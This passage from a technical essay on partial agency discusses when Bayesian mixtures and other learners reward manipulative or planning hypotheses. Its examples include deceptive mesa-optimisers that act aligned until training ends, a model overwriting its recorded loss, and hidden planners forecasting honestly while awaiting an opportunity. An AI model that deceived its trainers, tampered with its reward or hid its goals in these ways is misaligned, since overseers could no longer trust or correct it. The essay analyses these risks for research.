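which here is 13.7/0.1, or 137. The evening saving does not appear in the formula, because both hypotheses receive it. A manipulation that saved 5 nats each evening would last no longer against the free rider than one that saved half a nat.

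Solomonoff induction contains a free rider for every computable manipulator if it also contains a program that forecasts the mornings honestly. The free rider combines that program with the manipulator's method for the evenings. In the usual prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. If the manipulator loses 0.1 nats to the free rider on each pair, every extra bit the free rider needs keeps the manipulator ahead for about seven more pairs.

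The mixture becomes less accurate when the free rider displaces the manipulator, and its loss rises from about 0.99 to 1.39 nats a day. A learner that minimized its total loss would have kept the manipulator. Demski saw this failure as a good thing because it discourages a predictor from changing events to suit its forecasts. Free riding would also explain how a predictor can be a partial agent even if nobody has forbidden it to manipulate events.

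One reader objected that programs closer to full agency might be simpler than programs that ignore some channels of influence, so Solomonoff's prior might favour them. Demski agreed that this could make manipulators common in practice, and limited his claim to which hypotheses survive in the long run. Free riders can take a long time to catch up. The one in the example would need nearly 14,000 pairs if manipulation lowered the manipulator's log score by 0.001 nats a pair. The argument also requires a rival that can recognise the easy questions, and a hypothesis that plans ahead may be too complex to imitate.

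In the traffic example, a manipulator with little weight could not move the published forecast far enough, so it would lose 0.1 nats a day from the start without any benefit. It would first have to gain weight by forecasting honestly.

### Ofer's argument about evolution

A commenter called Ofer argued that evolutionary algorithms would favour this kind of manipulation. These algorithms keep a population of models, copy the ones that score well, make small random changes to the copies, and discard the other models. Ofer reasoned that a parameter value that lowers future losses would be more likely to survive into the final model.

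Ofer later gave an example with two rounds of training. The correct answers in round one are random, so no model can beat chance. But if a certain parameter is large, the model's predictions in round one make the questions in round two easier. The parameter has no direct effect on the model's predictions in round two. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the current loss, so it would not tend to increase this one in either round. He expected evolution to increase it, because models with a large value would do better in round two.

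Demski asked why those models in particular would do better. The whole population faces the same questions in round two, so models with a small value of the parameter benefit just as much. Ofer agreed that his example was wrong, withdrew the argument, and added a correction to his original comment under *Partial Agency* in November 2019.

In Ofer's example the manipulation does not worsen a model's score in round one, so evolution would not select for or against the parameter. If a large value made that score even slightly worse, evolution would reduce the parameter. Ofer's argument would work if the algorithm tested each model in its own copy of the world, because only that model would then get the easier questions. Demski also allowed for this case, saying that anyone who can simulate an environment can optimise a model's total performance from outside, which a learner in a single ongoing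 world cannot do.

### Imitators of saboteurs

Writing messages in the diagnostic logs doesn't lower a saboteur's log score. An imitator that makes the same forecasts but writes nothing gets the same log score in every round, so the relative odds of the two never change. If the imitator starts with ten times the saboteur's weight, the ratio stays at ten to one. Together they still come to outweigh the hypotheses that don't predict the sabotage.

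How much this helps depends on how people treat the messages. If they read every message whatever its author's weight, the imitator doesn't change what happens. But suppose, as before, that people act on a message with a probability equal to its author's weight. The event is certain if they act and has a 1% chance if they don't. A saboteur with no imitators eventually has nearly all the weight and makes the event almost certain. If there is an imitator ten times as probable as the saboteur, the saboteur ends up with about 9% of the weight, and the event happens in about 10% of rounds.

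The imitator has cut the frequency of the sabotage to about 10%, but it hasn't made the mixture more accurate, because an event that happens 10% of the time is harder to forecast than one that is almost certain.

So when sabotage doesn't make the saboteur's own forecasts less accurate, imitation dilutes it without eliminating it. When sabotage works through a deliberately bad official forecast, an imitator can skip that forecast and overtake the saboteur, just as the free rider overtakes the traffic manipulator. Whether a manipulation survives imitation depends on how much accuracy the manipulator loses, regardless of whether the manipulation helps or harms the mixture.

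### Paying for earlier work

In the traffic example, the free rider keeps all the nats it saves in the evening. If it had to transfer 0.05 of them to the manipulator each time, the two would score equally. Bayes' rule includes no such transfers, but researchers have built them into systems that learn to act, where an early step often contributes to a later success.

An early design was the bucket brigade, which Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, described for systems made of many small rules. Each rule has a condition, an action and a number called its strength. When its condition holds, the rule bids a fraction of its strength for the right to act. If it wins, it pays the bid to the rules that set up its condition, and it may later receive bids from rules that build on its work. Its strength changes from $s$ to

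$$s' = s - bs + u + v,$$

where $b$ is the fraction it bids, $u$ is any reward from outside, and $v$ is the total it receives from the rules that act next.

Suppose the last rule in a chain bids one eighth of its strength and receives a reward of 10 each time. Its strength settles at 80, where its bid equals its reward, and the rule before it then also receives 10. Credit reaches the start of the chain in this way, but it takes about $n$ repetitions to travel back $n$ steps. Holland noted that a general rule such as "going home", which stays active throughout a plan, can speed this up. It collects the reward at the end and, the next time the plan runs, passes some of its strength to the rule that started the plan.

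This system also had parasites. Holland considered a rule that sends the signal a useful rule requires but doesn't do the other work the useful rule depends on. The useful rule then often fails to act, so the parasite pays its own bid, earns nothing and goes broke. But he set aside the case in which the parasite and the real contributor are active at the same time. In the simplest version of his scheme, the useful rule divides its payment equally among the rules that signalled to it, so a parasite that signals alongside the contributor takes half.

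Parasites of this kind proved hard to remove. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, another of Demski's posts, describes how they helped split the field. Researchers who took the Pittsburgh approach stopped rewarding individual rules and evolved whole sets of rules that succeeded or failed together. This prevents a parasite from earning rewards of its own, but it also means that useful rules can't be rewarded individually. Holland's camp, which took the Michigan approach, kept the internal economy that rewarded individual rules.

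### Who owns the result

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blamed the parasites on a lack of property rights. In Holland's system many rules are active at once and share any reward, so a rule can profit just by being active when the reward arrives, even if it makes the system perform worse. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, pointed out that Holland's economy could also create money from nothing.

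In Eric Baum's alternative, the Hayek machine, one agent owns the entire world at any moment. Baum introduced it in 1996 in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, where a new agent could enter the market only if it had a higher expected value than its direct competitors. In the 2000 version, each agent is a small program that estimates how valuable the world would be after its actions, and bids that amount if it can afford to. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and then offers the world in the next auction. An owner can keep the world at no cost by outbidding everyone else, because it pays itself.

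Successful agents create mutated copies of themselves, lend them starting capital and take about a tenth of their profits. Agents that lose their starting capital disappear. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary and no trade creates money, then a new agent can profit only by increasing what the whole system receives from the world. This assumes that agents make only profitable trades, but those that don't will eventually go broke.

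Such a market would let the traffic manipulator recover the 0.1 nats it lost by manipulating. After its morning forecast, it would own the right to predict an easy evening, worth 0.5 nats to any hypothesis that knows the pattern. Free riders would bid against one another for that right, pushing its price towards 0.5. The market is designed to do this for systems that have to learn multi-step plans, but it gives anyone who wants a predictor that doesn't influence the world a reason not to add these payments.

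The machine's best-known results came from Blocks World, a puzzle in which a learner copies a column of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes an earlier version that could solve arbitrary problems of this kind when given simple hints and rewards for partial progress. The 2000 version was rewarded only for a finished copy and solved almost all random problems with columns 200 blocks high, while competing methods could handle columns of at most 8 blocks. A similar system learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

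Baum and Durdanovic also tested their explanation by breaking the system's rules. In one set of runs they drew each auction's winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids, so bidding the most no longer guaranteed that an owner kept the world. The system never solved problems with more than six blocks in these runs. When the researchers let trades create money, agents learned to exploit this and left the hard problems unsolved.

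These comparisons are good evidence that ownership mattered within their system, but the system may have been fragile. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version, Hayek4, which typically stalled at columns of five blocks. When they installed a known solution of five rules by hand, it reached columns of 30 within 1,000 problems. Progress became much slower once they allowed new agents to enter, probably because every newcomer automatically won its first auctions and disrupted the working team. They had changed some details, including the size of the reward, so their result doesn't show that the original failed. They also got the machine to solve a small maze that required one bit of memory.

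### How much competition the payments need

Twenty-four years after the first Hayek machine, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that earlier work had lacked. They used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If $b^{(1)}$ and $b^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest bids, the winner at step $t$ earns

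$$r_t+\gamma\,b^{(1)}_{t+1}-b^{(2)}_t,$$

where $r_t$ is any immediate reward and $\gamma$ discounts the payment from the next buyer. Chang and colleagues proved that it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid the true long-run value of its action. The highest bidder at each step is then the agent that the best overall plan would choose, although each agent considers only its own next sale.

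The formula creates money when the two highest bids differ, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays the second-highest. If the two highest bids are 100 and 0, the seller receives 100 and the buyer pays nothing. The proposed fix is to include at least two copies of every agent. Copies value the world equally, so at this equilibrium the two highest bids are the same and no money is created.

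In one experiment, a society of these agents had to move along a chain of six positions, with a reward only at the far end. Without copies, the versions that conserved money learned to bid almost nothing, so hardly any of the reward reached the agents that made the early moves. Adding copies restored these payments, and the best version included copies and gave the seller exactly what the buyer paid. The same design learned to rotate and shift distorted images of digits until a fixed classifier could recognize them, and averaged 0.933 out of a possible 1. The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but learners can settle into a worse one. Copies make this less likely because competition between them removes bids that are far too high or too low.

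In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) argue that exact copies would not survive in a real market, because the winner would pay the full value of what it buys and make no profit, leaving its operator no reason to take part. In their simulated chains of translators, when any step had only one buyer, that buyer learned to bid almost nothing. The agents before it could not cover their costs and went bankrupt, and the failure spread back to the start of the chain. By the same logic, a traffic manipulator with only one free rider to sell to would earn very little.

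The payments persisted when each step had several similar but not identical translators. Gemp and colleagues tried four bidding methods. Two translators per step were enough for two of the methods, and four were enough for all of them. The researchers then built a market of language-model agents that find and combine news and reference documents. It answered 73.4% of questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for a single controller using the same model. Part of the gain may come from a central assessor, which rated each agent's relevance to guide the bidding. The researchers leave malicious bidding and collusion for future work, so it is unclear how well the market would work with deliberate parasites in it.

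All these designs sell the whole world to one agent at a time. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose dividing it into "goods", so that many agents can work at once and each needs to value only what it buys. They show that a neural network's calculation of an output can be a special case of such a market, though its usual training method is not. The proposal has no experiments, and it assumes a procedure for finding prices and assigning ownership. Difficulties with prices and ownership let parasites into Holland's system, where many rules also acted at once.

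### Whether the payments themselves help

Recent systems combine payments with other kinds of learning, which makes their successes harder to interpret. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. Each agent has its own instructions, fixed bid and wealth. Rich agents produce variants of themselves, and new agents replace bankrupt ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run. Its average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single agent without that limit.

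On financial research questions, the full system averaged 52.5%. Removing the auctions lowered this to 48.0%, but removing the new agents that replace failed ones lowered it to 26.0%. Replacing failed agents seems to have mattered much more than the auctions in that test.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) isolated the payments more directly in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*. Three agents took turns trying to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. The agent with the highest bid $b_t$, a number between 0 and 1, acted at turn $t$. It kept a share $1-b_t$ of the value that followed and passed the rest to the agent that had acted before it. These credits determined how training changed each agent's model. On new game worlds, the team scored 41.5, compared with 20.3 for a single model trained with the same computing power.

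The researchers then replaced the bids with random numbers when dividing the credit, but still let the highest bidder act. The team's training score fell from about 42 to about 31, so how the system divided the credit made a substantial difference. A team that took turns instead of bidding reached 15.

Xu and colleagues also trained the bids in a way that should be hard for parasites to exploit. They returned the game to an earlier turn, let the second-highest bidder act instead, and compared the results. An agent that just happens to be active when things go well gains nothing from this comparison, because the team does just as well without it. The method requires returning the world to an earlier state, which a predictor cannot do once people have read its forecast and acted on it.

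## A hypothesis that plans ahead inside a learner that does not

The traffic manipulator could be a simple program that forecasts 71% every morning for no reason. But a hypothesis could also be a planner, a program that works out what each possible forecast would lead to and picks the one with the best long-run result. The mixture itself does no planning, but a planner can still work within it, because a hypothesis that loses weight in one round stays in the mixture and can regain that weight later.

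### Losing now to win later

Adding up the updates from $n$ events gives the log-odds of hypothesis $a$ against hypothesis $b$:

$$\ln\frac{w_a^n}{w_b^n}=\ln\frac{w_a^0}{w_b^0}+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[\ln p_a(x_t)-\ln p_b(x_t)\bigr].$$

The sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a hypothesis that loses ten nats to a rival this week and gains twelve next month ends up two nats ahead, just as it would if the gain had come first.

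Suppose a planner starts with 90% of the weight and an honest rival has the other 10%. In the first round the planner deliberately gives a bad forecast and loses 5 nats relative to its rival. The mixture publishes nearly the same forecast, and people react by permanently changing their habits. Only the planner models the new habits correctly, so it then gains an average of 0.1 nats a round on its rival. Its weight drops to 5.7% after the bad forecast, returns to 90% 50 rounds later, and passes 99.9% after another 50.

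This plan needed the planner's influence only once. With 5.7% of the weight, the planner could hardly change the published forecast, so a plan that also relied on its influence in the next round would have failed.

*Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) counts such slow recoveries among the main weaknesses of Bayesian averaging. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) remedies this by spreading the prior over sequences such as "follow A until round 1,000, then follow B". The learner then starts to follow B almost as soon as B begins to predict better. In the version that *Learning with Random Learning Rates* describes, a switch at round $t$ has prior probability $1/(t(t+1))$, so a switch at round 1,000 carries a penalty of about 14 nats, plus a smaller one for the choice of hypothesis. A planner that had lost 100 nats in its early rounds would have to recover only a fraction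 of them, so the change that helps the learner adapt faster also makes long-term plans easier to carry out.

### What an imitator needs

To prevail, a planner has to outscore every rival over the whole record. Its most dangerous rival is a free rider that makes the planner's good forecasts and skips the deliberately bad ones. Suppose this imitator's program is $K$ bits longer than the planner's. Under a prior that halves with every bit, the imitator starts $K\ln 2$ nats behind. Let $C_n$ be the total that the planner has lost on deliberately bad forecasts by round $n$, and $E_n$ the total that the imitator has lost by mispredicting what the planner brings about. The imitator has more weight than the planner when

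$$C_n > E_n + K\ln 2.$$

The handicap $K\ln 2$ is fixed, so if the planner keeps losing more per round than the imitator does, the imitator eventually overtakes it, as in the traffic example. A single loss smaller than the handicap isn't enough. With $K=20$, the imitator starts 13.9 nats behind. If the planner sacrifices 5 nats only once, an imitator that makes no mistakes gets to within 8.9 nats and stays there, with about one seven-thousandth of the planner's weight. If the planner makes the same sacrifice every 100 rounds, the third one puts the imitator ahead.

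The handicap may be small. A planner has to compute the honest forecast to work out how much weight it would lose by giving a bad one. If its program keeps the honest forecast separate from its final output, an imitator can be a copy of the planner with one line changed to output that forecast. The copy runs the same search, so it can predict exactly what the planner will do. Solomonoff induction's mixture includes all such edited copies.

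A mixture with a short list of hypotheses may not contain an imitator of the planner. Limits on computation can also exclude imitators. An imitator that isn't an edited copy of the planner may have to simulate the planner and then make its own forecast. If the planner already uses all the time the mixture allows, no time is left for the second step. A rougher imitation might fit within the limit, but it gains on the planner only if it loses less weight through its mistakes than the planner loses through its sacrifices.

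A capable planner that wants weight in the long run could work out that repeated sacrifices are a bad plan whenever the mixture contains good imitators. It might do better to make a single well-chosen sacrifice, or to forecast honestly until circumstances change. While it forecasts honestly, it gets the same scores as any other honest forecaster with the same information, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights.

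Bayes' rule therefore allows inner planners, because the update doesn't depend on how a program arrives at its forecasts. A planner gains weight relative to its rivals only when planning has led to a higher total score than theirs. Updating doesn't create planners, because a mixture contains only the hypotheses it started with. The prior determines how much weight planners start with.

### When the simplest solution is a search

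Learners that build new programs might produce planners. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce an inner optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They stress that a mesa-optimiser is a whole trained system rather than a small agent hidden inside one. A planner in a mixture fits this description, since each hypothesis is a complete program.

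Their toy model measures search effort in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidate solutions. An outer learner has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of task that have nothing in common. Building a program that can do $x$ bits of search for itself costs $f(x)$ bits, and the learner divides the rest among the tasks, so each task receives

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Varied tasks favour inner optimisers because more inner search is worthwhile as long as the next bit of it takes fewer than $N$ bits to build, where $N$ is the number of kinds of task. If $f(x)=x^2$, for example, the best $x$ is $N/2$, which is 5 bits for 10 kinds of task and 50 bits for 100, provided the learner has at least 2,500 bits available.

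A preference for short programs also favours hypotheses that plan ahead. Listing every turn through one long maze takes many bits, whereas a general maze solver takes few, so a learner that looks for short programs might find the general solver even if it has only seen that maze. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, because searching takes time. Solomonoff's usual prior penalises only length. Adding a time penalty would also lower the weight of any imitator that has to simulate a planner, so it might remove both planners and their main competitors.

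Most training methods improve a program in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm may be useless until much of it is in place, so training might never reach a complete one. A Bayesian mixture avoids this obstacle because every program in its class is there from the start.

An inner optimiser might search only for the best answer to the current question, without planning ahead. To plan across rounds, it needs an objective that extends past the next update. Hubinger and colleagues thought it unclear when training would encourage such an objective, but found it most plausible for tasks that can't be done well without planning across rounds.

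### The debate under *Partial Agency*

Demski did not think his free-rider argument ruled out inner optimisers. He suggested in *Partial Agency* that when one emerges, all of training's adjustments can feed into that single coherent structure, and few rivals could exploit its strategy "because they don't know enough to do so". This seems plausible for a single neural network, which has no edited copies of itself to compete with, but much less plausible for Solomonoff induction, which contains such copies from the beginning.

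Demski added that an inner optimiser could behave myopically. It could have longer-term values but give myopic answers throughout training, or its values could be myopic but very different from what its designers wanted. It might also never get an opportunity to influence later questions.

On hidden values, Evan Hubinger argued in the comments that a full agent can behave as if it were myopic, and so survive selection, if it discounts the future or is deceptive. He also objected that full agents may be simpler to specify than partial ones.

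Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper illustrates deception with a robot that runs through five episodes. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible, and training can change it only after the first two episodes. If it goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. To choose the second plan, the robot has to know what its trainers are selecting for and expect the selection to end.

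The weights of a Bayesian mixture never stop changing, but a hypothesis that plans ahead could wait until it has a lead. A planner with 99.99% of the weight is 9.2 nats ahead of all its rivals combined, and it can lose that much to them before the odds are even. It can build such a lead only over hypotheses that forecast worse. If the mixture contains an honest hypothesis with the same information, the planner's lead over that hypothesis never exceeds its advantage in the prior.

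Waiting also gives a planner no extra weight. A program that forecasts honestly for a year and then prints error messages has the same record for that year as a planner that is waiting to act. A planner that misjudges when to act loses weight. So the case for expecting hidden planners in a mixture has to rest on the prior, as Hubinger's point about simplicity does.

In reply, Demski distinguished between what wins in the limit and what is common in the prior. Suppose the planners' programs are 10 bits shorter than the honest forecasters', so the planners start with about 1,000 times as much weight. If they lose 0.01 nats a round by manipulating, the honest forecasters catch up after about 700 rounds, and the planners' share of the weight eventually goes to zero. Until the honest forecasters catch up, anyone who uses the mixture gets mostly planners' forecasts. If the planners instead forecast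 honestly while they wait for an opportunity, they lose nothing, and the ratio stays at about 1,000 to one however long they wait. Demski's claim about the limit thus covers planners that keep losing weight by manipulating, but not planners that forecast honestly while they wait.

Rohin Shah explained partial agency by comparing real learning with an imagined algorithm that runs outside the universe. The algorithm simulates all of history, scores an agent at the end, improves it and starts again, so it would produce a full agent. A real learner is part of the world it learns about and can't replay history, so it misses some effects of its own outputs and becomes only a partial agent. But Shah doubted that a capable model would stay that way. A model that can reason could work through the same argument, and if it were trying to maximise some simple function of the universe's history, it should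 move towards full agency.

Demski granted that a very intelligent system can change the rules. He claimed only that learning can encourage partial agency as long as the rules don't change. Shah's conclusion also depends on the goal he gives the model. A model that cares only about the score of its current forecast could follow Shah's reasoning and still find no reason to change.

Wei Dai described a model whose goal is a low number in the memory location where its loss is recorded, which requires no interest in the future. The model would answer a wide range of questions well until it learned enough to output a string that exploits a software flaw and overwrites the number. Another commenter thought this goal unlikely because representing it requires a complex model of the computer, much as caring about the spread of one's DNA requires some knowledge of genetics. Dai replied that simpler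 goals would score worse on sufficiently varied training data, so enough training might still favour this goal.

A Bayesian mixture has the same weakness because it updates on the recorded outcome. If a hypothesis forecasts with certainty an outcome its rivals gave 1%, then secretly changes the record to show that outcome, it gains 4.6 nats relative to them. It would gain the same amount by making the outcome actually happen.

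### Tests of myopic learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners that should be myopic sacrifice present performance for future performance. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both centred on zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round is zero and so easy to predict. Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error, so this lowers the learner's total loss if the first number's variance is normally more than 0.25.

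In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting now earns ½ more than cooperating, whatever the agent did last time. But always cooperating earns 0 a round, while always defecting earns −½.

Learners with ordinary training almost never manipulated the numbers or settled on cooperation. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed both tests, especially when replacements were frequent. The researchers scored each learner only on its last step before a replacement, but each had its own copy of the environment, so investing one step earlier made its last step easier. Even selection on an immediate score can therefore favour investment in the future.

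The researchers countered this by rotating the learners among the copies, so that the benefit of each investment went to whichever learner came next, which could free ride on it. Manipulation and cooperation fell almost to their levels under ordinary training, although a population of ten with a replacement after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The rotation didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendations.

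A Bayesian mixture resembles the rotated version, because all its hypotheses are tested on the same events and can share the benefit of a manipulation. The experiments therefore support Demski's argument about what such a learner rewards. They provide little evidence about whether learners produce planners, because a single number determined how often the agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated, so the agent could learn to cooperate without representing the future.

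In one experiment without a population, Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, set to count only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which earns 0, and defection follow defection, which earns −½. This correlation made cooperation look about as good as defection, so the agent behaved as if it cared about future reward only because it misjudged the immediate reward of each action.

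*Non-myopia stories* (2023) collects ways in which myopic training might yield non-myopic models. Its commenters disagreed about what population-based training would produce in richer settings. One expected habits that had worked in the past, without any calculation of consequences. Another replied that planners would outcompete models that act from habit, because planners can respond to a new situation before selection has had time to act. The second argument gets stronger as the environment becomes more varied, much like the argument in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model. But a planner has to predict well enough to make up for the extra resources planning takes, and these experiments didn't test that.

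### Short-sighted aims and patient behaviour

Training that rewards only immediate results can still produce a model that cares about later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, describes this as the difference between myopic training and myopic cognition. It also argues that even myopic cognition may not be enough, using the example of a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes away 10 points in the next episode.

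An agent that cares only about the current episode would normally press the button, but it will refrain if it believes that its earlier self reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its earlier self probably pressed too, and its total for this episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its earlier self probably refrained too, and the total is 0.

Uncertainty can have the same effect. If the 10-point penalty applies to every episode after the thousandth, an agent that doesn't know which episode it is in will refrain when it thinks the chance of being past that point is more than 10%.

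A myopic learner can still select against such reasoning. An agent that refrains gives up a point in every episode, whatever its earlier self did, and a rival that presses collects it. *Non-myopia stories* notes that myopic training works against this kind of cooperation when cooperating lowers the immediate reward. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expected ordinary reinforcement learning to encourage defection because it selects single actions. The commenter thought population-based training might encourage cooperation because it selects whole policies. A Bayesian mixture also selects whole programs, but other programs in the mixture can share the benefits of one program's cooperation.

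A score for immediate results can also contain a judgement about the future. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of a programmer who rates each new software feature by how many users it will attract. A system that predicts long-term user numbers and chooses features accordingly gets the best immediate ratings. The log score contains no such judgement, because it depends only on the forecast and the recorded outcome.

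*Non-myopia stories* also restates the argument from simplicity, that "collect as many stamps as possible" is a shorter goal than the same one with a deadline of midnight. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by contrast, argues that predictors are the easiest known case for giving an inner optimiser the intended goal, because the goal of predicting accurately is so simple. Both arguments rely on the lengths of goals written in English. Nobody has measured how long these goals are inside the programs that a learner finds, so simplicity isn't yet evidence for either side.

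Good performance in training doesn't show which goal a system has learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both goals led to the same behaviour and reward in those levels.

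### The conjecture that no learner yields full agency

In 2019 Demski conjectured that no learning system yields full agency, meaning that it eventually learns to make every available Pareto improvement. His argument in *The Credit Assignment Problem* starts from a difference between learning to predict and learning to act. After each event, a predictor can compute which forecast would have scored best, and therefore which way to adjust. A learner that acts receives only the reward that followed. It can't infer from that reward alone which of its earlier actions earned it, or what it would have received for doing something else. For that it needs a model of its environment, or some assumption that can take its place.

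Demski looked for exceptions among methods that supposedly learn without a model. One, by Glasmachers and Schmidhuber, tries out every possible strategy for longer and longer periods. It works only if the environment keeps returning to the same states, so that a bad trial does no lasting harm. An earlier method of Schmidhuber's does not need that assumption. It regularly compares recent rewards with the lifetime average and undoes its latest changes if the recent rewards are worse. Demski pointed out that subtracting the time elapsed from every reward would defeat this method. Rewards would then fall whatever the agent did, so it would keep undoing its improvements.

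The other half of the argument is that any learner that relies on a model is myopic in some way. If the learner's need for good results could influence the model, its predictions might become convenient rather than accurate. The learner therefore has to keep its other goals from influencing its predictions. That leaves one part aiming at accuracy and another aiming at reward, and Demski argued that these amount to two different agents. A full agent would serve one goal in everything it does, including forming its beliefs.

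Demski called the argument potentially crazy and did not think it very likely to be right. He also saw reason to doubt the conjecture, because an agent with conflicting aims often benefits from making itself more consistent. A system close to full agency might therefore become a full agent by itself. The conjecture is hard to test because he never specified what it means to learn every Pareto improvement. It also leaves out the case Shah described, in which someone can simulate the whole environment and restart it.

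Even if the conjecture is true, a Bayesian mixture can contain a full agent. The conjecture limits what learning encourages, but the mixture's prior may already include a planner. If that planner forecasts honestly, the updates will not remove it.

Demski also considered whether partial agents might be "bags of full agents keeping each other down". On this view, a predictor doesn't manipulate events because the planners inside it block one another. He found the idea a little true but not very useful, since it explains partial agency by assuming that full agents already exist. The traffic example supports his doubt, because the free rider drives out the manipulator even though it pursues no goal and never looks past its current forecast.

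## Experts who misreport their beliefs to gain weight

A bad forecast helps a planner only if it changes something in the world. A forecaster with no influence on events can still gain by misreporting its beliefs, because under Bayes' rule a lie can raise the weight it expects to have after the next event. Bayarri and DeGroot (1989) studied this problem for human experts in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*. Each expert reports a probability distribution to a decision maker, who weights the experts and updates the weights after seeing the outcome. An expert who cares about the updated weight may do better with a dishonest report.

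Suppose an expert with 1% of the weight thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, while every other expert reports 70%. If the expert reports 60%, its weight falls to 0.86% if it rains and rises to 1.33% if it stays dry. By its own beliefs, its expected next weight is 0.6 × 0.86% + 0.4 × 1.33%, or 1.05%. If it reports 0% instead, rain leaves it with no weight, but a dry day raises its weight to 3.26%. Its expected next weight is then 0.4 × 3.26%, or 1.30%, which is higher than if it reports honestly.

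Write $b$ for the expert's belief, $p$ for its report and $M$ for the others' forecast. An expert with very little weight hardly affects the mixture's forecast, so it expects its weight to be multiplied by about

$$b\,\frac{p}{M}+(1-b)\,\frac{1-p}{1-M}.$$

On average, the expert earns 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 per unit of probability it places on rain and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 per unit it places on a dry day. It therefore puts all its probability on a dry day, as a gambler who cared only about average winnings would.

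An expert with more weight also moves the mixture's forecast, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. Its expected next weight is highest when its report brings the mixture's forecast to

$$m^*=\frac{\sqrt{bM}}{\sqrt{bM}+\sqrt{(1-b)(1-M)}},$$

or as close to that as it can get. Here $m^*$ is 65.2%, between the expert's belief and the others' forecast.

| Expert's weight | Report that maximises expected weight | Expected next weight if honest | Expected next weight with that report |
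|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1.05% | 1.30% |
| 20% | 46% | 20.59% | 20.88% |
| 50% | 60.3% | 50.549% | 50.550% |
| 90% | 65% | 90.04% | 90.11% |

So a minor expert exaggerates its disagreement with the others and a dominant expert understates it, though only the minor expert has much to gain from misreporting.

### Expected weight and expected log-odds

Bayarri and DeGroot also identified the only utility functions of the updated weight that always make honesty the best policy. The log-odds of the weight is one of them. The expected change in the expert's log-odds against the others is

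$$b\ln\frac{p}{M}+(1-b)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-M},$$

which is largest at $p=b$. In the example, honesty gains 0.0226 nats on average. A report of 0% has a 60% chance of sending the log-odds to minus infinity, and nothing can bring them back.

Changes in log-odds add up from round to round, so the average change determines the long-run result. The figures in the next table hold if the expert is right about the 60%, the days are independent, and the others always report 70%.

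| Rounds | Expected weight if always honest | Expected weight if always reporting 0% | Chance that the liar has any weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 1.30% | 40% |
| 3 | 1.15% | 1.74% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 0.83% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.57% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Lying gives the expert a higher expected weight than honesty for four rounds, but only because a lucky liar gains a lot of weight. By the tenth round the liar has almost certainly lost all its weight. The honest expert needs about 200 rounds to reach even odds.

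The update rule can favour lying hypotheses only by letting them accumulate weight, and over many rounds it doesn't. Having many liars changes this little. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses with equal weights, one for each possible pattern of ten wet and dry days, and each forecasts its pattern with complete certainty. One of them always survives and looks highly skilled. But the group's combined weight changes exactly as if it were a single expert who reported 50% every day, and that expert gains only 0.0024 nats a day on the others, about a tenth of what an honest expert would gain.

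Lies can still do damage when an expert cares about its next weight. If the only expert who knows the true probability is 60% loses its weight by lying, the mixture keeps forecasting 70% and loses 0.0226 nats a round more than it would by forecasting 60%. Its ordinary regret stays low because that measure compares the mixture with what the experts reported. Measuring the damage requires comparing the mixture with the best expert's beliefs, a measure that later papers call belief regret.

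### Experts who care about their credibility

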